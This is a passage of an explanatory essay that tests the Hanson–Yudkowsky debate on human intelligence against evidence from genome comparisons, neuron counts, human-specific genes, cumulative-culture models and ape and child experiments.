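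Estimates of the genetic difference vary with the method. *High divergence in primate-specific duplicated regions* cites studies in which insertions and deletions affect 3.0% to 11.9% of the sequence, compared with 1.2% to 1.5% for single-letter differences. *MUMmer4*, which describes a genome alignment program, reports that 98.07% of letters match across 2.78 billion aligned positions. The remaining 1.93% is higher than the 2005 figure of 1.23%, probably because the newer alignment covers more of the genome and the older count left out some small gaps.

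Until recently, these comparisons skipped the most repetitive parts of ape genomes, which sequencing machines could not read reliably. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) read the chromosomes of six ape species almost from end to end. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with another, and gaps covered five to fifteen times as many letters as single-letter differences. The highest values come from comparing gorillas with humans.

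Part of the mismatch is technical, since alignment programs fail in repetitive DNA, and much of the rest is repetition that grows and shrinks quickly. It therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees are much less like us than people thought. Even the two sets of chromosomes inside one gorilla differ by nearly 14% on this measure. *Characterization and potential functional significance of human-chimpanzee large INDEL variation* lists 26,509 medium-sized gaps between humans and chimpanzees, and 70% of them involve transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Yoo and colleagues also found 1,140 inversions among the species they compared, but the human line had only a fifth of the number they expected for a branch of its length. Judged by these rearrangements, humans would seem to have changed unusually little, which suggests that rearranged DNA is a poor measure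 of changes in design.

### A clock rather than a measure of design

Most changes to DNA make no noticeable difference to the animal. They accumulate from copying errors at a fairly steady rate, so the number of differences between two lineages mainly reflects how long ago they separated. Yoo and colleagues used the stretches of DNA they could align reliably to estimate that humans and chimpanzees split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, a little earlier than Yudkowsky's five million.

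Chance also affects which species a stretch of DNA resembles most. Across 39.5% of the genome outside the sex chromosomes, the family tree of the DNA differs from that of the species. In some of those places humans are closer to gorillas than to chimpanzees, because the common ancestors carried several versions of the stretch and the species happened to keep different ones. This resemblance is not evidence that part of the human design is gorilla-like.

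A small percentage of a genome is still a lot of DNA. At two bits per letter, three billion letters come to about 750 megabytes, and 1.23% of that is roughly nine megabytes, enough for a substantial program. A quotation in the discussion on the LessWrong page *neuroscience basics for lesswrongians* dismisses most of the 750 megabytes as "almost certainly junk", and a reader from the life sciences objects that such DNA finely controls the activity of genes. The reader overstated the case if he meant all of it, but the number of differences that matter depends heavily on how much of this DNA has a function. Even if only one in a thousand of the 35 million single-letter differences altered how a brain grows or works, there would be 35,000 of them, about half of which arose in the human lineage.

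Proteins are a firmer starting point. *A Scan for Positively Selected Genes* compared 20,361 human and chimpanzee coding regions and found 103,606 differences in 17.7 million aligned DNA letters, or 0.6%. That is about half the rate for the whole genome, presumably because selection removes many changes that damage proteins. Based on the paper's averages, about 44% of the differences alter the protein, which amounts to some 45,000 changed amino acids, or about two per gene. Few of these changes have any known connection with the brain.

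In 1975 the geneticists Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson argued that human and chimpanzee proteins were too similar to explain how different the animals are. They concluded that the important changes were probably in regulation, meaning when, where and how strongly genes are active. The complete genomes give some support to this view. Yoo and colleagues identified 3,268 regions that changed unusually fast on the human line, and these regions overlap with gene switches far more often than expected by chance. One is in ADCYAP1, a gene that is less active in the part of the human motor cortex that controls speech and in the matching cells of songbirds that learn their songs. By contrast, among 19,244 primate genes, Yoo and colleagues found only six that were largely restricted to humans, and one of those also turned up in gorillas.

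Nobody has yet worked out what most of these candidate regions do, and most of them may have nothing to do with intelligence. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* extends the comparison to twenty sets of chromosomes, eight of them human, to separate differences between species from differences among people.

So the Skeptic's claim that chimpanzees should manage "95% as well" starts from a number that has no bearing on performance. The same number doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument either. His inference about the designs of minds depends on how many mutations mattered, and two animals that share 99% of their DNA can differ in one such mutation or in fifty thousand.

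### A larger primate brain

Comparing brains is a more direct way to look for a change in design. Fossil skulls preserve a brain's volume but not its cells, so researchers can count neurons only in living or recently dead animals. The volumes below are commonly cited approximations.

| Group | When it lived | Brain volume | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | about 390 cm³ | about 7 billion, counted |
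| Australopithecines | about 4 to 2 million years ago | about 450 cm³ | 7 to 8 billion, estimated |
| *Homo erectus* | about 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | about 600 cm³ early, over 1,000 cm³ late | 9 to 14 billion, estimated |
| Modern humans | from about 300,000 years ago | about 1,350 cm³ | about 16 billion, counted |

The estimates for the extinct groups come from drawing a straight line between the values for chimpanzees and modern humans. On these figures, the human brain has three and a half times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a little over twice as many neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. For more than half of the time since the split from chimpanzees, our ancestors had brains not much larger than an ape's. Brain volume then roughly tripled in about two million years.

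The counts come largely from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found a way to dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in a sample. She found that larger rodent brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, whereas in primates the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what the primate pattern predicts for a 1.5-kilogram brain. The human brain seemed to be built like other primate brains, but unusually large.

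Her work also changes how to interpret Yudkowsky's remark that the human brain is three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. *Neurons all the way down* (2018), a blog post about an interview with her, explains that the number of neurons in most primates rises with body mass, but that the other great apes have fewer neurons than this trend predicts because their diets supply too few calories to support a larger brain. If she is right, humans look extraordinary partly because we compare ourselves with apes whose brains are small for their bodies.

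There are good reasons not to read too much into this pattern. The 2009 figure rests on the brains of four men, and the primate trend comes from a handful of species, so a moderate departure from it would be hard to see. More importantly, a neuron count leaves out how neurons connect, which kinds there are and how long they take to mature. Neuron counts also don't track ability well across distant species. Researchers have counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of a long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number.

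Researchers dispute even the proportions of the brain's parts. Yudkowsky's figure for the prefrontal cortex, six times what one would expect, suggests that evolution favoured one region. But in 2016 Herculano-Houzel's group found that humans have about the same share of their neurons there as other primates do. In 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues mapped brain scans and found that the region's share of the cortex is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Either way, the human cortex has no large part that a chimpanzee's lacks, which agrees with what Yudkowsky said at Jane Street. But much of the redesign could have happened at a scale too fine for such maps to show.

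### Two genes that only humans have

If a few mutations were enough to enlarge the cortex, the change could still count as small, no matter how many DNA letters differ elsewhere in the genome. Yoo and colleagues mention three human-specific genes or gene families that earlier research links to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Each began as a partial copy of an older gene, and biologists have tested two of them, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, especially thoroughly.

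ARHGAP11B appeared about five million years ago, soon after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues in Dresden identified it while searching fetal tissue for genes that had no counterpart in mice and were active in the dividing cells that produce human cortical neurons. When they put it into the developing brains of mouse embryos, the dividing cells multiplied, and in about half the cases the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, began to fold. The next year they traced the effect to a change in one DNA letter, from C to G. The change makes the cell cut 55 letters out of the gene's message, and the protein then ends in a sequence that the original gene does not produce. A version without the change did not have the same effect on the cells.

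The group later moved to animals closer to humans. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains. For ethical reasons, they ended the pregnancies after 101 days of the usual 150 or so. By then the fetuses had a larger cortex, more neurons in its upper layers and the beginnings of folds. In 2022 Jan Fischer and colleagues added ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee brain organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, and the number of dividing cells increased. Blocking the gene's action in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level.

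In 2018, two teams, one in Santa Cruz and one in Brussels, reported that the NOTCH2NL genes strengthen a signal that keeps the cells that give rise to neurons dividing. The longer such a cell divides before turning into a neuron, the more neurons it can eventually produce. When the Santa Cruz team deleted the genes from human organoids, the cells matured too early and the organoids stayed smaller. Chimpanzees and gorillas carry broken copies. In the human line, part of the parent gene apparently overwrote the damaged section three to four million years ago, and the copy began to work.

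This is the best evidence that few genetic changes were needed, since one altered letter in one duplicated gene visibly affects how much cortex an animal grows. But more cortex is not the same as more intelligence, and the marmosets did not grow up, so their intelligence was never tested. Mice that carry ARHGAP11B did better than ordinary mice at a task that requires flexible memory, which is a long way from human reasoning. If the dates are right, these genes were also not sufficient for larger brains, because a working NOTCH2NL was present for a million years or more while australopithecine brains stayed close to the size of an ape's.

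### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) granted that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but thought this told him very little because most of the difference between the two is "almost certainly algorithmic". He meant that it lies in the procedures the brain runs. He reasoned that an organ can change size quickly when selection strongly favours it, so if quadrupling an australopithecine brain were enough to produce a human one, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

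He then asked why brains had grown at all if the main improvement was in software. A body has a limited supply of energy, and selection should divide it so that an extra unit yields about the same number of surviving offspring whether it goes to the brain, the immune system or anywhere else. The human brain takes about 20% of the supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%, and additional thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the freed energy should go to other organs, just as a person whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can increase the total amount that people spend on it. This is why he claimed that better wiring had made larger brains worth having, and he also concluded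 that the returns on thinking had not fallen steeply.

A simple model shows what this inference requires. Suppose a brain that burns E units of energy does a·E units of thinking, where a is the efficiency of its software. Suppose also that the benefit grows with the square root of the thinking done, so that each extra unit helps less than the last, and that each unit of energy costs the animal c in offspring it could otherwise have had. The net benefit is

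F = B·√(a·E) − c·E

where B stands for how much the animal's way of life rewards thinking. Selection favours the brain for which F is greatest:

E = a·B² / (4c²)

Brains would grow to four times their size if their software became four times as efficient, if a different way of life doubled the value of thinking, or if different food made energy half as hard to get. We cannot tell from the size of fossil skulls which of the three happened. If energy became easy enough to get, brains could have grown even while the returns on thinking were falling steeply, which is the case Yudkowsky thought he had ruled out.

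Easier access to food energy is a serious rival explanation. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated that a primate with a human body and a human number of neurons, living on the raw diet of other primates, would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating. They concluded that cooking, which makes food easier to digest, had removed this limit, an idea that the anthropologist Richard Wrangham had already proposed. This is hard to reconcile with the archaeology, because signs of regular fire use are scarce before about 400,000 years ago, long after brains had started growing. Alianda Cornélio and colleagues argued in 2016 that raw meat could have supplied enough energy without cooking, which would still mean that diet was what changed.

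Ecology may also have raised the value of thinking. In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model of how much energy mothers and their growing children invest in brain, body and reproduction, and used it to find which challenges produce a brain and body of human size. The best match was 60% ecological challenges such as finding food, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. They suggested that culture helped keep the returns on larger brains high. Such models depend on many assumptions, but this one reproduces the growth in brain size without requiring that better software came first.

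If food or ecology limited brain size, the long period of small brains no longer counts in favour of Yudkowsky's account. An ape whose environment could not support a bigger brain would be expected to go four million years without much brain growth, however quickly brain size could otherwise have evolved. Changes in selection pressure also affect his estimate, as well as how far the pace of evolution can guide engineers.

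Other fossils fit Yudkowsky's view better. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 420 cm³, barely larger than a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists found its remains in a cave with stone tools. Skulls about 1.8 million years old from Dmanisi in Georgia belong to early humans who had already left Africa. In 2021 Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues concluded from the impressions inside such skulls that their frontal lobes were still arranged much like an ape's, and that the modern arrangement appeared between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. The brain's organisation could therefore change separately from its size. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that software mattered, but it doesn't justify his "almost certainly" or his view that software accounts for most of the difference.

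He said he could conclude little else. Difficult births might explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a brain would be superintelligent. But birth does not seem to limit brains to exactly their present size, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He therefore doubted that selection had pushed strongly for bigger brains in recent times. A brain 25% larger than average is not enough for superintelligence, because people with such brains already exist and are not superintelligent.

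His main lesson was the one he had drawn in 2008, that human intelligence did not take a hundredfold increase in computing power. This holds whether software, food or ecology drove the growth, but it doesn't show which change produced the gains. He admitted knowing relatively little about how much size alone contributes. He suggested that size and software may have reinforced each other, since a better procedure is more useful in a larger brain.

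### Which "small change" survives

There is little evidence for the popular idea that a few tweaks turned an ape into a human. Single mutations can enlarge a cortex, but nobody has shown that a few of them produce a human mind, and the human and chimpanzee genomes differ enough to allow for thousands of useful changes. Yudkowsky's "whole bag of design improvements" fits what biologists know much better, though nobody knows how many improvements there were.

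The change looks small in terms of hardware. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, of much the same types and in much the same layout. The difference evolved in roughly 6 million years, or 240,000 generations of 25 years each, which is short compared with the hundreds of millions of years the ape brain took to evolve. Anyone who expects vastly greater abilities to require vastly more hardware has to explain this case.

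Step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument, that fairly small changes in a mind's design can have very large effects on its abilities, should therefore be reworded to say that a modest enlargement of a primate brain, and an unknown number of changes to its wiring and development, came before an enormous increase in what one species could do. We cannot tell from biology how much of that increase came from the individual brain, because the people who built cities and laboratories had also inherited earlier people's knowledge.

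## Can culture explain human dominance without a special brain design?

Hanson thought it could. In his summary after the Jane Street debate, he argued that the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture, and that human dominance can be explained without a big advantage in brain architecture. Chimpanzees have culture too, in the sense that groups differ in habits their members pick up from one another, but he thought they did not have enough of it. Language made human culture more precise and easier to carry between people and places. Humans also had more use for what they learned, because their hands were free and they ranged more widely.

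He added that culture has a threshold, below which it brings only minor benefits. Two species with very similar brains could have very different futures if one fell just short of the threshold and the other just passed it. Yudkowsky had attributed the same pattern to a small change in the design of the mind.

On stage, Hanson allowed that "some architectural thing" in the human brain might have made language and shared culture possible, but he said nobody knows exactly what changed in humans or how much of it was architecture. In his summary, he argued that whatever appeared first in humans did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made their ability to do so grow faster, so any improvement in the brain must mainly have helped innovations to spread. On this view, the change improved how people shared knowledge more than it improved individual thinking.

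Hanson also asked the audience to imagine people with a better brain design living by themselves in a forest. He said ordinary humans would still outcompete them because of all that ordinary humans have built up since they began to talk. This illustrates well how much inherited knowledge matters, but the AI Yudkowsky predicted would not be isolated. In the debate transcript, he describes an AI that downloads whatever it wants from the Internet and absorbs it very quickly. The analogy would be closer if the forest people had a good library and could read it in a week.

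Hanson's account is stronger on science, which Yudkowsky had listed among his reasons to expect powerful insights about thinking. Hanson answered that science needed enough people in close enough contact, and that others had probably tried something similar earlier on too small a scale. This explanation requires no change in the brain. Humans' ability to understand and alter the world rose enormously within a few centuries, far too short a time for much biological evolution.

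### Jobs for chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's question about why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist was harder for Hanson to answer. In the summary, he expanded his answer about domestication by separating demanding jobs from simple ones. People with low IQs cannot do the most demanding work either, he wrote, and there is no reason to believe they lack some special architecture that clever people have. Chimpanzees seem intelligent enough for plenty of simple jobs, but like most animals they refuse to take orders, and humans have domesticated only a tiny fraction of species. He told the audience that a chimpanzee can learn a task and do it for a couple of hours, but at some random moment in the next week it will go crazy and smash everything.

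Yudkowsky did not dispute that a tame chimpanzee could hold some job in a laboratory, and joked that it could edit a journal. He asked whether it could be an innovator, but the discussion moved on without an answer.

Chimpanzees do not sweep floors because they are not domesticated, but that doesn't explain why they make no discoveries. Dogs and horses are domesticated and take orders well, yet they contribute no ideas. Hanson's comparison with people of low IQ also has a weakness, because nearly all such people learn to talk, while apes do not, even when raised among humans. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised an infant chimpanzee named Viki in their home, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. Apes have poor vocal control, and later ones did much better with hand signs or symbol boards, but none came near the language of a three-year-old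 child.

Chimpanzees like Viki and bonobos like Kanzi lived among humans and had a fair amount of goodwill towards their teachers, but they learned only a small part of what the people around them knew. So humans and apes differ in how much culture an individual can absorb, and a human upbringing doesn't remove the difference. Hanson can accept this difference, since he thought that any change in the brain served the spread of knowledge, but it means that culture cannot be the whole explanation of human dominance.

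### Keeping knowledge and adding to it

A short calculation shows how much can follow from a difference in absorbing culture. Suppose each generation learns a share r of what the one before it knew, and then adds an amount a of its own. The share r is the transmission fidelity. If one generation has a stock of knowledge K, the next has

K′ = r·K + a

The stock stops growing when each generation loses as much as it adds, so that (1 − r)·K = a, and therefore

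K = a / (1 − r)

| Share kept (r) | Stock settles at | Time to get halfway there from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a | 1 generation |
| 0.9 | 10a | about 7 generations |
| 0.99 | 100a | about 69 generations, or 1,700 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000a | about 693 generations, or 17,000 years |

Inventiveness, a, is the same in every row. If chimpanzees kept half of what their parents knew and humans kept 99%, humans would end up with fifty times as much knowledge without being more inventive.

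Hanson can take this as support because the power lies in the accumulated stock and no individual thinks better than before. Yudkowsky can too, because a mutation that raised r from 0.9 to 0.99 would be a modest change in one ability but would eventually multiply the stock by ten. The same increase in r also has a larger effect as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 eventually doubles the stock, as doubling a would.

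The calculation is also consistent with Hanson's remark that the first human advantage raised only the rate of growth. If r rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in a population that has settled at 10a, the next generation has 0.99 × 10a + a = 10.9a, which is only 9% more. If people had instead become ten times as inventive, the next generation would have 0.9 × 10a + 10a = 19a, almost twice as much. The archaeological record is far too coarse to show what happened in a single generation, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

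So far the stock grows faster as r rises but there is no threshold. Hanson's threshold appears if knowledge also helps people to find more of it. Let each generation add a further amount b·K, in proportion to the stock it started from:

K′ = (r + b)·K + a

The stock still settles if r + b is below 1, but it grows without limit if the sum is above 1. With b at 0.02, a population that keeps 97% of its stock each generation settles at 100a, while one that keeps 99% grows its stock by at least 1% per generation. The sum r + b works like the multiplication factor k in Fermi's atomic pile.

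This model simplifies a great deal. Knowledge doesn't come in equal units, and hard things are easier to lose than simple ones. The model also treats r, a and b as separate abilities, although better general intelligence might raise all three. For example, a learner who understands why a step matters is less likely to leave it out.

Transmission fidelity also depends on more than the brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists some early improvements that probably had a genetic basis, such as the abilities to share attention, guess what others are thinking, and use complex language. Later improvements came from culture itself, as people broke skills into simpler steps, found general principles that made details easier to remember, and began to teach deliberately. Compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. Some of the rise in r therefore came from the accumulated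 culture that r was helping to build.

### Simulations of the ratchet

Psychologists and biologists call the same process ratcheting, because people keep each improvement while they work on the next. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, argued that humans ratchet because they copy accurately. Magnus Enquist and colleagues then showed mathematically that how long a tradition survives rises exponentially with how accurately people copy it. People have little time to improve a tradition that usually dies out within a few years.

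*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a group's traditions to test whether accurate copying is enough to produce cumulative culture. The group starts with two of the ten simple traits its members could invent from scratch. At each step, it invents another, combines two of the traits it has, modifies one, or loses one. More useful traits are less likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland varied the chance of loss, which stood in for inaccurate copying, from 0.2 to 0.7. They found that small changes in fidelity could lead to cumulative culture. Combining and modifying traits mattered less, and invention from scratch hardly mattered at all.

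Lewis and Laland stress that they did not assume major changes in brain architecture, which sounds like Hanson's view. But their set-up makes a sharp threshold likely. Since nearly every step adds or removes one trait, the collection tends to grow if the chance of loss is below about a half and shrink if it is above. They also gave every group some ability to combine and refine the traits it had. They found what happens when loss falls, but left open whether it can fall that far in an ape without a change to its brain.

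According to *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), loose copying can evolve when it is hard and rare for individuals to work things out for themselves, and it does best with simple skills and easy problems. Accurate copying evolves under different conditions, which may be harder to meet. That would explain why many animals learn from one another but few, perhaps only one, build on what they learn.

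### Tests on apes and children

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests dealt with the physical world, such as following a hidden object, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and orangutans got 59%. Other tests dealt with social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a pointing finger or working out what a person was trying to do. Children got about 74% of these right, and both kinds of ape got about 35%.

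The children led only on the skills that let a child learn from other people, as Hanson's account requires. If the general design of the human mind were better, they should have led on both kinds of test. Critics have pointed out that humans tested both groups, so the apes faced another species, and that the children had a parent in the room. These differences would matter most on the social tests. The children had also spent two and a half years in human culture before they were tested.

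Children's lead in social learning may also explain why they later pull ahead of apes on physical tasks. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages and found that two-year-olds and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By the age of four the children were ahead on those too, while the apes had stayed at their earlier level. One would expect this if learning from others speeds up learning about everything else, but also if the human brain simply goes on developing for longer.

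In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues looked for the ratchet using a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order. Pushing a door sideways released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Animals received carrot, then apple, then grapes, and children received increasingly attractive stickers. Participants worked on the box in groups, so that a solution could spread.

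| Who | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 or 3 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees in four groups | 30 hours per group | 5 | 1 |
| One group of capuchin monkeys (22 one year, 18 the next) | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 35 children aged three and four, in eight groups | 2.5 hours | 19 | 15 |

The children copied each other's movements, and Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases of direct instruction and 215 gifts of rewards among them. They saw neither instruction nor gifts in the animals. All fifteen children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had copied others. Of the eight who solved nothing, seven had no such help. The team found no sign that the animals failed because others stole their food, because dominant animals kept the box to themselves, or because they were content with the easy reward. In a second experiment, the team trained one chimpanzee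 in each of four other groups to solve all three stages, but her companions did little better.

This was strong evidence of a difference in behaviour, but Dean and colleagues had not tested, as a control, whether a child could solve the box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, which Dean helped to write, reported that children can reach the last stage without social support. If so, the box did not require cumulative culture, and part of the children's advantage may have been ordinary problem-solving. Victoria Horner, who studies learning in chimpanzees, objected in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that the children might have been less generous if the reward had been candy. She thought chimpanzees had the right elements for cumulative culture and just took longer to invent and spread new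 behaviour.

Some researchers make the stricter claim that apes never copy know-how they could not have worked out on their own, and that a tradition spreads because one animal after another reinvents the same thing. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this, which required a skill that no chimpanzee in the study would invent. At a sanctuary in Zambia, the researchers installed a machine that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball in, and pushed it shut. Two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, had the machine and plenty of balls for three months. They broke the lid off and ate the peanuts, but none of them worked the drawer.

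The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her during 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts. A statistical analysis of who had watched whom gave almost no support to the idea that they had learned alone. The strict claim is therefore too strong, because chimpanzees can copy a skill they failed to invent.

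The copying was also unreliable. Rachel learned after nine observations and then used the machine 926 times. Renate watched 406 successful attempts and never succeeded herself. About 50 of the 64 untrained chimpanzees failed to learn the skill, although it had only a few steps, earned them peanuts and could be watched for weeks. In the model's terms, their r is well above zero but too low for much to accumulate.

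*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* also reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not learn to make or use stone flakes, even after full demonstrations. Another obstacle is giving up a method that already works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to open a box and then saw a trained female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked, but most switched when the experimenters made the old method much less efficient. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, gave a similar choice to 167 children aged three to five, and most of those who had learned the slow method switched.

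Copying something one could not invent does not seem to take much brain. Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues reported that bumblebees learned a two-step puzzle from trained nestmates after other bees had failed to solve it for up to 24 days. So humans must differ in how reliably and widely they copy, and in what they do with what they learn.

Experiments on adult humans also support Hanson, suggesting that a group can become more capable while each mind in it stays the same. In these experiments, a chain of people try to improve something, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, with each person learning from the one before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews this work and concludes that improvement is likelier when people can teach or talk and when groups are larger. Improvement can happen even when nobody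 understands why the product works, as long as people copy the successful versions.

### When knowledge began to accumulate

If cumulative culture explains the human rise, archaeology should show when it began, but most of what early people made has rotted away, leaving mainly stone. Lewis and Laland trace deliberate toolmaking to *Homo habilis* 2.5 million years ago. Regularly shaped hand axes, which take skill to make, appeared by 1.8 million years ago. Around 300,000 years ago, people made wooden spears with grooves that may have held flint points, and built shelters with hearths. Between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago, standard sets of blades, needles and drills became common, along with art and long-distance transport of materials. Archaeologists have since found stone tools from 3.3 million years ago at Lomekwi in Kenya.

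Old stone tools don't prove that their makers had cumulative culture. In 2022 William Snyder, Jonathan Reeves and Claudio Tennie gave people who knew nothing about stone-knapping the materials for it and a task that required a sharp edge. Without instruction, the participants worked out all the earliest knapping techniques. They had grown up with knives and scissors, so they already knew about cutting tools. Still, if one person can invent a technique in an afternoon, early toolmakers didn't have to learn it from others.

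In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to find when tools became too complicated for one person to invent. They counted the procedures used to make stone tools over 3.3 million years and compared them with a baseline of one to six procedures, the range that apes, untrained people and random flaking can achieve. Tools stayed within the baseline until about 1.8 million years ago. From then until 600,000 years ago they took four to seven procedures, barely above the baseline. The number then rose quickly, to as many as eighteen. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture probably began around 600,000 years ago, though they allowed that it could have started earlier in materials that do not survive.

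That date is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which culture came first. By 600,000 years ago many human brains were already close to three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so most of the growth in brain size had happened before clear accumulation appears in the stone record. Accumulation was also slow at first. A stock that grew by 1% per generation would have doubled more than 300 times since then, but toolmaking only roughly tripled in complexity. So r + b must have stayed extremely close to 1 for most of that time, or else groups kept losing what they had gained when they shrank or died out.

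The later part of the record fits Hanson's view better. For most of the last 300,000 years, people with brains of modern size lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Their descendants built cities and satellites with much the same brains. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the human braincase reached its modern rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The brain may therefore have still been reorganising until then, but that cannot explain the changes of the last 10,000 years.

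### Henrich's feedback loop

In The Secret of Our Success (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that culture and genes drove each other's evolution. When early humans pass on useful skills, such as cutting up a carcass or cooking a root, those who learn them better eat better and leave more children, so genes for learning from others spread. Later generations can then retain more know-how, which makes good learning even more valuable. This process would lead to larger brains, longer childhoods and a tendency to copy successful people. Henrich also noted that humans have small teeth and short guts suited to cooked food, even though making fire has to be learned.

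His evidence that individual intelligence achieves little by itself includes stories of lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well enough. The Yandruwandha made cakes from nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills made the cakes too but skipped some of the steps, and they starved even though they ate their fill. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Despite their modern brains and a good deal of European knowledge, the explorers could not work out in a few months what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

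Henrich thought group size mattered too, because a large group is less likely to lose a skill when its best practitioner dies. His best-known case is Tasmania, which the rising sea cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand people ended up with much simpler tools than the mainlanders. Other anthropologists doubt isolation was the cause, since simple tools may have suited the island, and dispute whether larger populations usually have more complex technology.

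Henrich and colleagues, led by Michael Muthukrishna, later simulated the feedback in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. In their model, brains use energy, and individuals can learn alone or from others. If most of the population already learns from others, large brains and cumulative culture evolve under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of copying exceeds 0.85. If most begin by learning alone, which the researchers consider more plausible, the threshold rises to nearly 1. A few good social learners gain little when nobody around them knows anything worth learning, so the ability must spread while it is still a net disadvantage. This gives Hanson's threshold a precise form. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are biased against social learning, which may exaggerate the effect.

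It's uncertain what started the loop. Dean and colleagues thought that teaching, imitation and generosity made cumulative culture possible, and left open why those abilities evolved. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* considers whether teaching was a result of cumulative culture, since teaching is useful only when there is something difficult to pass on. The biologist Christophe Boesch, who spent over thirty years observing wild chimpanzees, thinks that our common ancestor already had the beginnings of cumulative culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes his examples of groups that seem to have refined methods other groups also use, such as cracking nuts with hammers and digging for termites. But researchers can only infer the history of these techniques, because nobody watched them develop.

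If Henrich is right, Hanson and Yudkowsky were each describing part of one process. The accumulated cultural content that Hanson emphasized made the human brain special, and as the brain changed, it allowed more content to accumulate. This feedback loop is a cascade in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Dividing the credit

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but that there are also many more humans, and they communicate much better. He compared explaining the human advantage to explaining a 20% return on an investment portfolio. The more of the return came from stocks, the less can have come from bonds. Likewise, the more of the human advantage came from large populations and writing, the less can have come from better brains.

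The comparison is not quite right, because returns on stocks and bonds add up, whereas the effects of brains and culture multiply. In the model, a species that was three times as inventive, and retained knowledge well enough to accumulate fifty times as much at the same inventiveness, would have 150 times as much knowledge. Inventiveness can't be credited with 3 of the 150, because without the extra inventiveness the species would have fifty times as much, and without the better retention only three times as much. Real cases are more extreme, since a chimpanzee in a human home learns little science and a human infant without any culture would learn none.

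Yudkowsky considered both sides of this objection. Even if brain implants let chimpanzees transfer skills to one another, he wrote, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. So writing and general intelligence are both necessary. But accumulating knowledge may still be a threshold that a species crosses only once. If humans have already crossed it, we can't expect an AI to gain as much by crossing it again.

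He replied that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold, and that AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills, like thousands of telepathic Einsteins. Then he considered why the first 1% might be worth more than the other 99%. Suppose what counts is the largest amount of thinking that can be combined. If a hundred million people share nothing, that is one person's worth. If they can combine 1% of their thinking, it is a million people's worth. Perfect sharing would multiply that by only another hundred.

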